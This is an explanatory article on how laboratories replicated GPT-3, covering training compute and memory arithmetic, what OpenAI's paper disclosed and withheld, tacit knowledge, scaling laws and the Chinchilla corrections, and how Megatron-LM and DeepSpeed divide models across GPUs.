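# Published recipes, open training code and the replication of GPT-3

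## What training a model of GPT-3's size requires

GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI, the American company that built it, published a detailed description in May 2020 but released neither the model nor the software used to train it. Nvidia and Microsoft had already released their own software for training very large models, Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed respectively. In 2021 and 2022, several laboratories trained models as large as GPT-3 or nearly so, and some of them used that software. How much the published description and the open software helped these laboratories depends on what training such a model involves.

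### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Its input is text split into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. For each token, the model performs a long series of multiplications and additions with its parameters to produce a probability for every possible next token. During training, software compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed and computes an error, called the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly. A training run repeats this over a very large body of text, usually for weeks or months, on hundreds or thousands of GPUs (chips that carry out many calculations at once).

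*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the model has 175 billion parameters and that OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters to process every token. Below, "GPT-3-scale models" are dense language models with 100 billion parameters or more, and "replication" means training a new model from scratch to match an existing one in design and performance.

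The size of a training run, its compute, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). A simple formula approximates it:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass takes two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about four more, because the software must compute derivatives with respect to both the parameters and the intermediate results. Using the exact parameter count of 174.6 billion, Brown and colleagues calculate a total of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. They leave out the attention operation, which relates tokens to one another, because it typically accounts for less than 10 percent of the total. They also express the figure as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, meaning that a machine sustaining a million billion operations per second would need 3,640 days.

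No GPU sustains its theoretical peak speed. The share of that peak that a training run achieves is called its utilization, and it varies greatly with the software. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), the Microsoft paper behind DeepSpeed's main memory-saving method, reports a test of Megatron-LM on a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers. Each V100, the type of Nvidia GPU that OpenAI used for GPT-3, performed about 5 trillion operations per second, under 5 percent of its peak. Microsoft's own system reached more than 38 trillion per GPU with 100-billion-parameter models on 400 V100s. If those speeds carried over to GPT-3, a cluster of 400 V100s would finish the run in about eight months at the higher speed and about five years at the lower one. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of Microsoft's system, because Megatron-LM at that time worked well within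 a single server and the test ran it across two.

### The memory arithmetic

A model of this size is also far too large to fit on one GPU, partly because of how computers store numbers. The standard format, FP32, uses 32 bits, or 4 bytes, per number, while FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits, or 2 bytes. FP16 keeps more digits than BF16 but cannot represent anything above about 65,500, and it rounds very small values to zero. BF16 covers roughly the same range of magnitudes as FP32 but keeps only two or three significant digits. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) explains that modern GPUs read and calculate with 16-bit numbers faster. Laboratories therefore use mixed precision, which means they do most of the arithmetic in 16 bits but keep an FP32 copy of the weights to preserve adjustments too small for the shorter format.

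Most large training runs also use Adam, an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter: the momentum, an average of recent gradients, and the variance, an average of their squares. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate that the weights, gradients and these averages together take 16 bytes per parameter, which comes to 2.8 terabytes for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

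| Held in GPU memory | Format | Bytes per parameter | At 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for the calculations | FP16 | 2 | 350 GB |
| Gradients | FP16 | 2 | 350 GB |
| Master copy of the weights | FP32 | 4 | 700 GB |
| Adam's momentum | FP32 | 4 | 700 GB |
| Adam's variance | FP32 | 4 | 700 GB |
| Total | | 16 | 2,800 GB |

The total of 2.8 terabytes would fill 88 GPUs with 32 GB of memory each, or 35 with 80 GB. The weights make up only an eighth of it. GPT-2, OpenAI's earlier model with 1.5 billion parameters, likewise takes 3 GB to store but at least 24 GB to train.

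Researchers still count 16 bytes per parameter, as *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) does. Using BF16 instead of FP16 doesn't change the total, and Intel's guide to DeepSpeed on its own processors lists the same items with BF16. Mixed precision doesn't reduce this part of the memory, because a run entirely in FP32 would need no second copy of the weights and would also take 16 bytes. Its benefits are faster training and smaller intermediate results.

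In addition to the 2.8 terabytes, the software has to store those intermediate results, the activations, from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. Rajbhandari and colleagues put them at about 60 GB for GPT-2 when it processes 32 sequences of 1,000 tokens at once. Discarding most of them and recalculating them when needed cuts this to about 8 GB but requires a third more computation. For a GPT-like model with 100 billion parameters, the activations take around 60 GB even with this method. Memory also fragments during long runs, and in extreme cases the researchers' jobs ran out of memory while more than 30 percent of it was still free. Some configurations also need more than the basic 2.8 terabytes. DeepSpeed's documentation page *Memory Requirements* lists 4 bytes for each gradient in FP32, which would raise the GPT-3 total to about 3.15 terabytes. Any real project would therefore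 need more than 88 GPUs.

The simplest way to use many GPUs is data parallelism, in which every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. On 32 GB GPUs, this runs out of memory above about 1.4 billion parameters, and GPT-3 is 125 times larger. Training it therefore requires software that divides the model across GPUs by splitting the matrices inside each layer, placing successive layers on different GPUs, or distributing the gradients and optimizer data. The GPUs then have to exchange results constantly, and if the model is divided poorly, utilization falls sharply because they sit idle waiting for data.

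### Keeping a run alive

Once the model fits and runs at a reasonable speed, the engineers have to keep it learning for weeks or months. The loss should keep falling, quickly at first and then slowly, but sometimes it jumps. Engineers call this a loss spike if the loss comes back down by itself. If it does not, the run has diverged and further training is wasted. The number format can contribute to these jumps, because a value too large for FP16 becomes infinity and can spoil the calculations that depend on it.

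Engineers usually protect a training run by saving checkpoints, copies of its state from which they can restart after a divergence or a hardware failure. For a faithful restart, a checkpoint must include Adam's running averages as well as the FP32 weights, which takes 12 bytes per parameter, or about 2.1 terabytes for a model of GPT-3's size. Saving more often takes more time and storage but reduces the work lost at each failure. Engineers may also have to judge whether a spike warrants any action, and whether to go back further than the latest checkpoint or change a setting before continuing.

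### What a follower needed

A laboratory that set out to match GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 needed four things. The first was a recipe for training the model, which covered its architecture, data mixture, schedule, and hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model's weights. The second was training code, including the part that spreads one model over many GPUs. The third was engineers who knew how to run that code on a large cluster and handle failures. The fourth was compute, which required money and access to a great many GPUs at once.

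OpenAI's paper helps with the recipe, and Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed help with the code. A laboratory can partly make up for a weakness in one requirement with another, for example by using more GPUs or taking longer if its software is mediocre. Engineering know-how is harder to replace, and running a model in a speed test is far from training it to completion. Rajbhandari and colleagues reported that their system could efficiently run models of 170 billion parameters, about GPT-3's size, but the largest finished model they could point to was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion.

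### Tacit knowledge

Philosophers and sociologists studied this kind of know-how long before language models existed. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) started from the observation that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, or even while holding a mistaken theory about it. Polanyi held that instruction helps but always leaves a gap that the pupil has to close by her own effort. He thought the same of intellectual skills. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but still has to learn at the bedside how to recognize the disease.

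In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how this affects laboratories trying to copy one another. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It was small and cheap, and someone who had already built the basic version could build another in a few days. In 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, interviewed their members, and later visited five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread.

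Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. The laboratories that succeeded learned through visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser itself, and two attempts to learn from people who knew all the details but had never built one failed. The experts did not always know which details mattered. One group received equations for the shape of the electrodes, was led to believe that the machining had to be very precise, and found the job impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly by hand and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on the electrodes alone.

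Collins's findings need care when applied elsewhere. He chose a new experimental field and acknowledged that it probably suited his thesis unusually well. He did not claim that building the laser from publications was impossible. Ordinary secrecy also explains part of the result. The early articles served mainly to claim priority, and scientists who felt they were competing answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing.

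In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) later distinguished several kinds of tacit knowledge, which he defined as what scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, in writing. These include tricks that people conceal or have no room to print, details that an expert does not think to mention and a learner does not think to ask about, and habits whose importance neither has noticed. The distinctions matter for GPT-3 because OpenAI could have published the training code but chose not to, whereas a feel for which loss spikes are harmless may be hard to write down even for engineers who would gladly share it.

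Collins also described ways such knowledge becomes routine, one of which is packaging a procedure so that users no longer need the skill. Open training code nearly does this. Unlike a copy of a laser, a copy of a program is identical to the original, and it contains thousands of small decisions that its programmers would never have thought to describe in a paper. But it does not contain their experience of running it, and the next laboratory will have a different cluster and different data.

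### The counterfactual question

How much the published materials contributed depends on how much later rivals would have replicated GPT-3 without them. The delay without OpenAI's paper and the delay without the open code need separate estimates.

The paper supplied a recipe and showed that it worked, and the second may have mattered more. A physicist whom Collins quotes said of the helium-neon laser, which takes great patience to start, "Once you know it will go you can do it." A company deciding whether to spend millions on a single training run is in a similar position. Still, others might have reached GPT-3's size without being shown. Brown and colleagues described their approach as a fairly straightforward enlargement of GPT-2's, and the largest published models had already grown from 1.5 billion parameters to 8, 11 and 17 billion, although OpenAI's jump to GPT-3 was tenfold. Similarly,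 Collins noted that a British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with an advanced version of the laser, though the simpler original design seems not to have occurred to them.

Without the open code, a laboratory would have had to write its own or accept low GPU utilization. How much this would have delayed the model depends on what else was holding the project back. If a laboratory had to wait nine months for its GPUs and could have written the software in six, the open code saved it engineers' salaries but did not let it finish the model sooner. If the GPUs were available from the start, the code could have saved the full six months.

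## What the GPT-3 paper disclosed and withheld

Brown and colleagues published most of GPT-3's recipe but very little about the engineering behind it. The published details are in the paper's methods section and a short appendix on training.

### The published recipe

OpenAI trained eight models of different sizes, each on 300 billion tokens, to test whether the loss would keep falling smoothly as models grew. The paper lists each model's number of layers, its width (how many numbers the model uses to represent a token) and its number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that relate tokens to one another). It also gives the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of tokens the model processes between adjustments to its weights.

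| Parameters | Layers | Width | Heads | Batch size (tokens) | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 768 | 12 | 0.5 million | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 350 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.5 million | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 760 million | 24 | 1,536 | 16 | 0.5 million | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 24 | 1 million | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2.7 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 1 million | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
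| 6.7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 2 million | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 13 billion | 40 | 5,140 | 40 | 2 million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | 96 | 3.2 million | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

These figures are enough to calculate the network's size. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, gives the number of parameters as about 12 × layers × width², excluding the tables that convert tokens and their positions into numbers. For the largest GPT-3 model, that comes to 173.9 billion. The tables add about 0.6 billion, and the total matches the 174.6 billion in OpenAI's compute calculation.

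The list contains small errors. It gives the 13-billion-parameter model a width of 5,140, but the model's 40 heads of 128 numbers each make a width of 5,120. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Meta's replication of GPT-3, uses 5,120. It also gives the 1.3-billion-parameter model 32 heads, because the 24 listed heads of 128 do not fit a width of 2,048.

The appendix gives the remaining settings. Adam uses β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, so each new gradient contributes 10 percent to the momentum and its square contributes 5 percent to the variance. Gradient clipping limits the gradient's overall length to 1.0, so that one unusual batch cannot move the weights too far. A weight decay of 0.1 pulls the weights toward zero.

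The learning rate climbs to its peak over the first 375 million tokens, a phase called warmup. It then follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of the peak at 260 billion tokens and stays there for the last 40 billion. The batch starts at 32,000 tokens and grows to full size over the first 4 to 12 billion tokens, depending on the model. Training updates the largest model's weights roughly 100,000 times.

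The description of the training text is also quite specific. A filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 60 percent of the training examples. WebText2, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, supplied 22 percent, two collections of books 8 percent each, and English Wikipedia 3 percent. OpenAI sampled more often from the sources it considered better, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

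OpenAI filtered Common Crawl by training a simple classifier to tell curated text from raw Common Crawl, then discarding documents at random, with low-scoring ones much more likely to be discarded. The appendix prints the rule as a line of code. Under that rule, a document scoring 0.9 out of 1 had a 42 percent chance of being kept, and one scoring 0.5 had less than a 3 percent chance.

### What the paper left out

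OpenAI withheld the code, the weights and the dataset. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the dataset exactly, because the paper describes Books1 and Books2, which total 67 billion tokens, only as "two internet-based books corpora".

Two sentences in the GPT-3 paper describe how OpenAI spread the model over its GPUs, dividing it both within each matrix multiplication and across the layers to limit traffic between servers. They do not give the number of GPUs, the number of pieces, the utilization or the length of the run. Later papers gave more detail. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of 530 billion parameters that Microsoft and Nvidia trained together. It reports that one copy occupied 280 GPUs, with each layer split eight ways and the layers divided into 35 groups, and it gives the speed per GPU on clusters of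 three sizes.

The GPT-3 paper only cites the GPT-2 paper for its initialization, the choice of random starting values for the weights. Initialization can determine whether a model learns at all. Smith and colleagues found that their model failed to converge when the starting values varied too widely. They used a standard deviation of about √(1/(3 × width)), or 0.004 for their model. Meta took its standard deviation of 0.006 from Nvidia's open Megatron-LM code, which included an example script for a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

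Neither the methods section nor the appendix mentions the number format used in training. OpenAI trained on V100 GPUs, whose 16-bit format is FP16, so it presumably used mixed precision with FP16 and found ways to keep values within that format's narrow range. Teams trying to replicate GPT-3 had to find their own ways to keep training stable. The BigScience workshop, an open research collaboration, trained a 176-billion-parameter multilingual model called BLOOM. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that the team's earlier experiments with a 104-billion-parameter model on V100s diverged irreversibly. Changing Adam's settings, weight decay and gradient clipping did not help. The team suspected FP16 and trained the final model in BF16 on newer A100 GPUs, which solved the problem.

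Brown and colleagues also give no account of loss spikes, restarts, hardware failures or settings they tried and rejected. Their appendix gives β₂ as 0.95 without a reason. Smith and colleagues chose the same value and explained that they had lowered it from the usual 0.99 to reduce spikes. The one mistake Brown and colleagues do report is in the data, where a bug left some benchmark questions in the training text. OpenAI considered it too expensive to train the model again. The published training curves show how the loss falls in a successful run, but OpenAI measured that loss on its own held-out text, so other teams couldn't compare their numbers with it directly.

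### What the scaling laws promised

Four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan and colleagues had given laboratories a way to estimate what a larger model would gain. They trained many models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed simple power laws. With enough data and training, the loss L of a model with N parameters is approximately

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5 percent. Going from the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG to GPT-3's 175 billion should lower it by about 16 percent. The exact values depend on the text and how it is split into tokens, but the power-law exponent can be used to estimate the gain from each further enlargement. With GPT-3, Brown and colleagues extended the trend by two orders of magnitude of compute beyond the original experiments and saw only a slight departure,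 if any. They also found that the models' scores on many language tasks improved as the loss fell.

Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's shape matters much less than its size. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. A team building a similar model could therefore choose dimensions that suited its own GPUs. BLOOM, for example, has 70 layers and a width of 14,336, and is almost exactly as large as GPT-3.

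The paper also advised laboratories on how to spend a fixed amount of compute. The best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73 and the amount of data only as compute to the power of 0.27. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. The paper favored larger models because they need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice looks odd at first, because the same paper found that the loss falls faster with more data than with more parameters. OpenAI followed the advice with GPT-3, training it on only 1.7 tokens per parameter.

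### How closely followers copied the settings

The settings that three later projects reported are very similar to GPT-3's.

| Setting | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | BLOOM | Megatron-Turing NLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 175 billion | 176 billion | 530 billion |
| Peak learning rate | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Full batch (tokens) | 3.2 million | 2 million | 4.2 million | 3.9 million |
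| Adam β₁, β₂ | 0.9, 0.95 | 0.9, 0.95 | 0.9, 0.95 | 0.9, 0.95 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient clipping | 1.0 | 1.0, reduced to 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Warmup | 375 million tokens | 2,000 adjustments (about 4 billion tokens) | 375 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
| Number format | Not stated | FP16 | BF16 | BF16 |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion scheduled | 366 billion | 270 billion |

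Common practice could explain some of this agreement, but not all of it. A warmup of 375 million tokens is an odd number to arrive at independently, and it appears in BLOOM and in Meta's smaller models. BLOOM's smaller versions also use the same series of learning rates as OpenAI's list, from 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ down to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Zhang and colleagues write that they largely followed GPT-3's settings, partly to reduce the risk of instability. For their largest model, they used a learning rate twice as high as GPT-3's and had to lower it during training.

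Microsoft and Nvidia needed a learning rate for a model three times the size of GPT-3, so they plotted OpenAI's learning rates against model size and extended the curve. A straight line through the values for OpenAI's two largest models, on logarithmic scales, gives about 0.48 × 10⁻⁴ for 530 billion parameters, and they used 0.5 × 10⁻⁴. OpenAI's list of settings for eight models was therefore more useful than the settings for GPT-3 alone, since it also showed how to adjust them for other sizes. At this scale, even a few failed trial runs would have been expensive.

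### What copying cost

The followers also copied GPT-3's amount of training data, which was a mistake. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at Google's DeepMind observed that most recent large models had trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. After training over 400 models, they concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tests.

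Hoffmann and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the earlier advice partly to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models and taken some of their losses from partway through a run. The learning rate is still high at that point, so the loss is higher than in a run planned to end there. This made short training look less effective than it is, which contributed to the conclusion that extra compute should go mainly into larger models. Most of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also very small, many under 100 million parameters.

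The Chinchilla formula makes it possible to estimate the cost of copying GPT-3. It predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For GPT-3, model size adds 0.061 and data adds 0.251, so the predicted loss is about 2.00, and most of the avoidable loss comes from too little data.

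The model that reaches the same loss with the least training compute has the same total penalty, 0.312, but a different split between size and data. Adding 1 percent to the parameters takes as much compute as adding 1 percent to the tokens, so at the minimum both must lower the loss equally. That requires α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β, which gives penalties of 0.141 for size and 0.171 for data. Solving for N and D gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.18 trillion tokens. Training this model would take 1.06 × 10²³ operations, about a third of GPT-3's total.

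That estimate is too favourable, because the published formula was wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed data for 240 of DeepMind's training runs from the positions and colours of points in a chart, then refitted the formula. They found that DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to distort the predictions noticeably. DeepMind's fitting software had also stopped before it reached the best values, as one of the lead researchers confirmed. The published formula recommends about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected one recommends about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used to train Chinchilla.

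| Version of the formula | Parameters | Tokens | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 15 billion | 1.18 trillion | 34% |
| DeepMind's values before rounding | 20 billion | 1.06 trillion | 42% |
| Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 41 billion | 0.78 trillion | 61% |

The last row is the best guide, and it puts the possible saving at about 40 percent instead of two-thirds. That estimate is still an extrapolation, because DeepMind's experiments stopped at about 16 billion parameters. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-extracted the data from DeepMind's charts and supports both equal scaling and the wider margin of error that Besiroglu and colleagues reported. Researchers are still revising the formula, and *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version that usually predicts losses more accurately.

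Megatron-Turing NLG was trained on even less data for its size, only half a token per parameter. According to the refitted formula, a model with about 51 billion parameters trained on 0.95 trillion tokens would have matched its loss with roughly a third of the compute.

Copying GPT-3's size also made the engineering harder. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 41-billion-parameter model takes about 660 GB and would fit on nine 80 GB GPUs, while GPT-3 needs 35. But the smaller model would have required 780 billion tokens of training text, more than twice what any of these projects had. Meta's collection held about 180 billion tokens, BLOOM's 341 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG's 339 billion. When the Chinchilla results appeared during BLOOM's training, the BigScience team extended the run by 25 billion tokens and had to reuse text from earlier in the run.

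## How Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed split a model across GPUs

A laboratory that copied GPT-3's size had to split the model across at least dozens of GPUs, and OpenAI had not released the software it used for this. Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed could do this, and both work with PyTorch, a free machine-learning library that was already widely used. Together they offer three ways to divide the work. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer, pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different GPUs, and ZeRO distributes the data that ordinary data parallelism would copy to every GPU. Apart from rounding, all three produce the same weights as a single GPU that was large enough would, so a laboratory could use the software with OpenAI's published settings.

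### Tensor parallelism

Each layer of a model like GPT-3 has an attention block, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to split both blocks across GPUs with little communication between them.

The feed-forward block multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a function called GeLU to every number in the result, and multiplies that by a second matrix B:

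Y = GeLU(XA)
Z = YB

In GPT-3, A has 12,288 rows and 49,152 columns, and B has the reverse. If two GPUs each take half the rows of A, each can compute only part of every sum in XA. GeLU is not linear, so applying it to the parts and adding the results gives the wrong answer. The GPUs would have to stop and combine their sums first.

Shoeybi and colleagues give each GPU half the columns of A instead. Each GPU then has complete values for its half of XA and can apply GeLU immediately. If it also holds the matching half of B's rows, it can do the second multiplication without waiting. The GPUs only have to add their partial results at the end:

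Z = Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂

This step is an all-reduce, an operation that adds up numbers from several GPUs and gives every GPU the total.

The attention block is easier to divide because its heads work independently. With eight GPUs, each holds 12 of GPT-3's 96 heads. Another matrix then combines the heads' outputs. The software splits this matrix by rows, like B, and finishes with an all-reduce. Each layer therefore needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Small steps such as layer normalization, which rescales the numbers, run in full on every GPU because repeating them is faster than sending the results.

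For each token, the model's output layer calculates a score for every entry in a vocabulary of about 50,000. Gathering all the scores on every GPU would take a great deal of communication, so each GPU handles part of the vocabulary and the software combines the scoring with the loss calculation, which leaves far fewer numbers to exchange. According to *MegatronLM*, Nvidia's announcement of the code, the programmers also padded the vocabulary from 50,257 entries to 51,200 because GPUs multiply matrices faster when the dimensions are multiples of certain numbers. A laboratory that downloaded the code got many such details without having to discover them.

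Nvidia used Megatron-LM to train a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 V100s. It ran 64 copies of the model, each split across eight GPUs. Each GPU ran at 76 percent of the speed that Shoeybi and colleagues had measured on a single GPU with a smaller model. The weakness of the method is that it needs very fast connections, because the GPUs sharing a copy have to wait for one another four times in every layer. Nvidia's servers had such connections between their own GPUs, but the links between servers were slower.

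### Pipeline parallelism

*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reports that tensor parallelism within one server of eight 80 GB A100s works for models of up to about 20 billion parameters. A larger model needs several servers, and pipeline parallelism suits the slower links between them because each group of layers, or stage, only has to pass its activations to the next one.

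The software splits each batch into microbatches, often of a single sequence each, because only one stage could work at a time if the whole batch went through together. When the first stage finishes a microbatch, it passes the result to the next stage and starts another. GPUs still sit idle while the pipeline fills at the start of each batch and while it empties at the end, because the software cannot update the weights until every microbatch is finished.

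The idle time is easy to calculate. With p stages and m microbatches, each GPU has m units of work and waits for p − 1 units while the pipeline fills and empties. As a share of the working time, the idle time is

(p − 1) / m

With 8 stages and 96 microbatches, this comes to 7.3 percent, but with only 8 microbatches it would be 88 percent. A laboratory can't keep adding microbatches indefinitely, because a very large batch makes learning less efficient. GPT-3's recipe sets the batch at 3.2 million tokens, or about 1,500 sequences of 2,048 tokens. These are divided among the copies of the model, so adding copies leaves fewer sequences for each.

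The order of the passes also affects memory use. If a GPU runs the forward pass for every microbatch before starting any backward pass, it must store activations for all of them. Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed use a schedule in which each GPU soon alternates one forward pass with one backward pass. The idle time is the same, but a GPU never holds activations for more than p microbatches.

Narayanan and colleagues reduced the idle time by interleaving the layers. With four GPUs and 16 layers, the first GPU would normally hold layers 1 to 4. In their schedule it holds layers 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the next GPU holds 3, 4, 11 and 12. Each stage is then half as long, so the pipeline fills and empties in half the time. If each GPU has v separate groups of layers, the idle share falls to

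(p − 1) / (v × m)

In the example with 96 microbatches, two groups per GPU would reduce the idle time from 7.3 to 3.6 percent. However, using v groups per GPU requires v times as much communication between stages. In Nvidia's tests, interleaving raised overall speed by up to 10 percent. Nvidia's documentation of the current library, *pipeline_parallel package*, still lists both schedules.

### ZeRO

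Microsoft started from data parallelism, in which each GPU keeps an identical copy of the model and of Adam's running averages. After each batch, the GPUs average their gradients and make the same update to their copies of the model. Rajbhandari and colleagues removed this duplication in three stages.

In stage 1, each of N GPUs keeps Adam's averages and the FP32 weights for only its share of the parameters. It updates that share and sends the new weights to the other GPUs. Stage 2 also divides the gradients. As soon as the backward pass produces a gradient, the software sends it to the GPU responsible for that parameter and frees the memory on the other GPUs. Stage 3 divides the 16-bit weights as well. Before a layer runs, the GPUs that hold its weights send them to all the others, which delete them after use and receive them again for the backward pass.

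The table applies the resulting formulas to GPT-3, with P for the number of parameters. It leaves out activations.

| Method | Bytes per GPU | GPT-3 on 64 GPUs | GPT-3 on 1,024 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 16P | 2,800 GB | 2,800 GB |
| ZeRO stage 1 | 4P + 12P/N | 733 GB | 702 GB |
| ZeRO stage 2 | 2P + 14P/N | 388 GB | 352 GB |
| ZeRO stage 3 | 16P/N | 44 GB | 2.7 GB |

Stages 1 and 2 need no more communication than ordinary data parallelism, in which each GPU sends and receives about two numbers per parameter for every adjustment. Stage 3 raises this to three, which for GPT-3 in 16-bit numbers means an increase from 700 GB to about 1,050 GB.

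Without stage 3, ZeRO alone cannot train GPT-3 on any number of GPUs, because each GPU must still hold all 350 GB of weights. But ZeRO can be combined with tensor parallelism. On 400 V100s in servers of 16, tensor parallelism can reduce the weights on each GPU to 22 GB. With stage 2, each GPU also holds about 6 GB of gradients and optimizer states, for a total of 28 GB, which just fits on a 32 GB card. This explains how Microsoft could run models of up to 170 billion parameters on 400 V100s.

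There is then little memory left for activations, some of which tensor parallelism duplicates across GPUs. Rajbhandari and colleagues also divided these duplicated activations among the GPUs. For a 100-billion-parameter model split 16 ways, this reduced the stored activations from 33 GB per GPU to about 2 GB.

ZeRO is also more convenient than tensor parallelism, which requires a version of the model written for it. ZeRO works with ordinary PyTorch models after a few changes. With stage 2, researchers could train models of up to 13 billion parameters without splitting any layers.

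### Combining the methods

In September 2020, Microsoft combined all three kinds of parallelism by adding pipeline parallelism to DeepSpeed and using it with Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism and stage 1 of ZeRO. It tested ten layouts on 800 V100s, using a model with GPT-3's width and 180 billion parameters. Layouts that used only tensor and pipeline parallelism were slow because they cut the model into pieces too small to keep a GPU busy. A layout with only pipeline and data parallelism ran out of memory. The best layouts used all three and reached 49 trillion operations per second (teraFLOP/s) per GPU, which Microsoft put at over 40 percent of the theoretical peak.

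In April 2021, Narayanan and colleagues published a more systematic study, with a rule for choosing the layout:

- Use tensor parallelism inside a server, up to the number of GPUs it contains.
- If the model still does not fit, use pipeline parallelism across servers.
- Once it fits, use data parallelism to add more GPUs.

The rule exists because the methods move different amounts of data. In GPT-3, each pipeline stage passes 50 MB of activations to the next for one sequence of 2,048 tokens. By the paper's formula, if each layer is split across eight GPUs, each GPU exchanges about 350 MB per layer for the same sequence, or 4.2 GB for a stage of 12 layers. Data parallelism also moves a lot of data, but only once per batch. Splitting the model reduces that amount, because a GPU with a 64th of the parameters averages only a 64th of the gradients.

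After tensor parallelism, all eight GPUs in a server hold the same activations, so a simple program would send the same data to the next server eight times. Narayanan and colleagues instead had each GPU send one-eighth of the data through its own network card, then reassembled the pieces over the fast links inside the receiving server. Without this change, interleaving was not worth its extra communication at larger batch sizes.

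They tested models of ten sizes on Selene, Nvidia's own supercomputer. An A100 has a peak of 312 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Parameters | GPUs | Tensor × pipeline × data | TeraFLOP/s per GPU | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 billion | 256 | 8 × 1 × 32 | 135 | 43% |
| 76 billion | 1,024 | 8 × 4 × 32 | 140 | 45% |
| 146 billion | 1,536 | 8 × 8 × 24 | 148 | 47% |
| 530 billion | 2,520 | 8 × 35 × 9 | 163 | 52% |
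| 1 trillion | 3,072 | 8 × 64 × 6 | 163 | 52% |

Utilization increased with model size because GPUs multiply large matrices more efficiently. A poor mix of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed, even on Selene's fast network.

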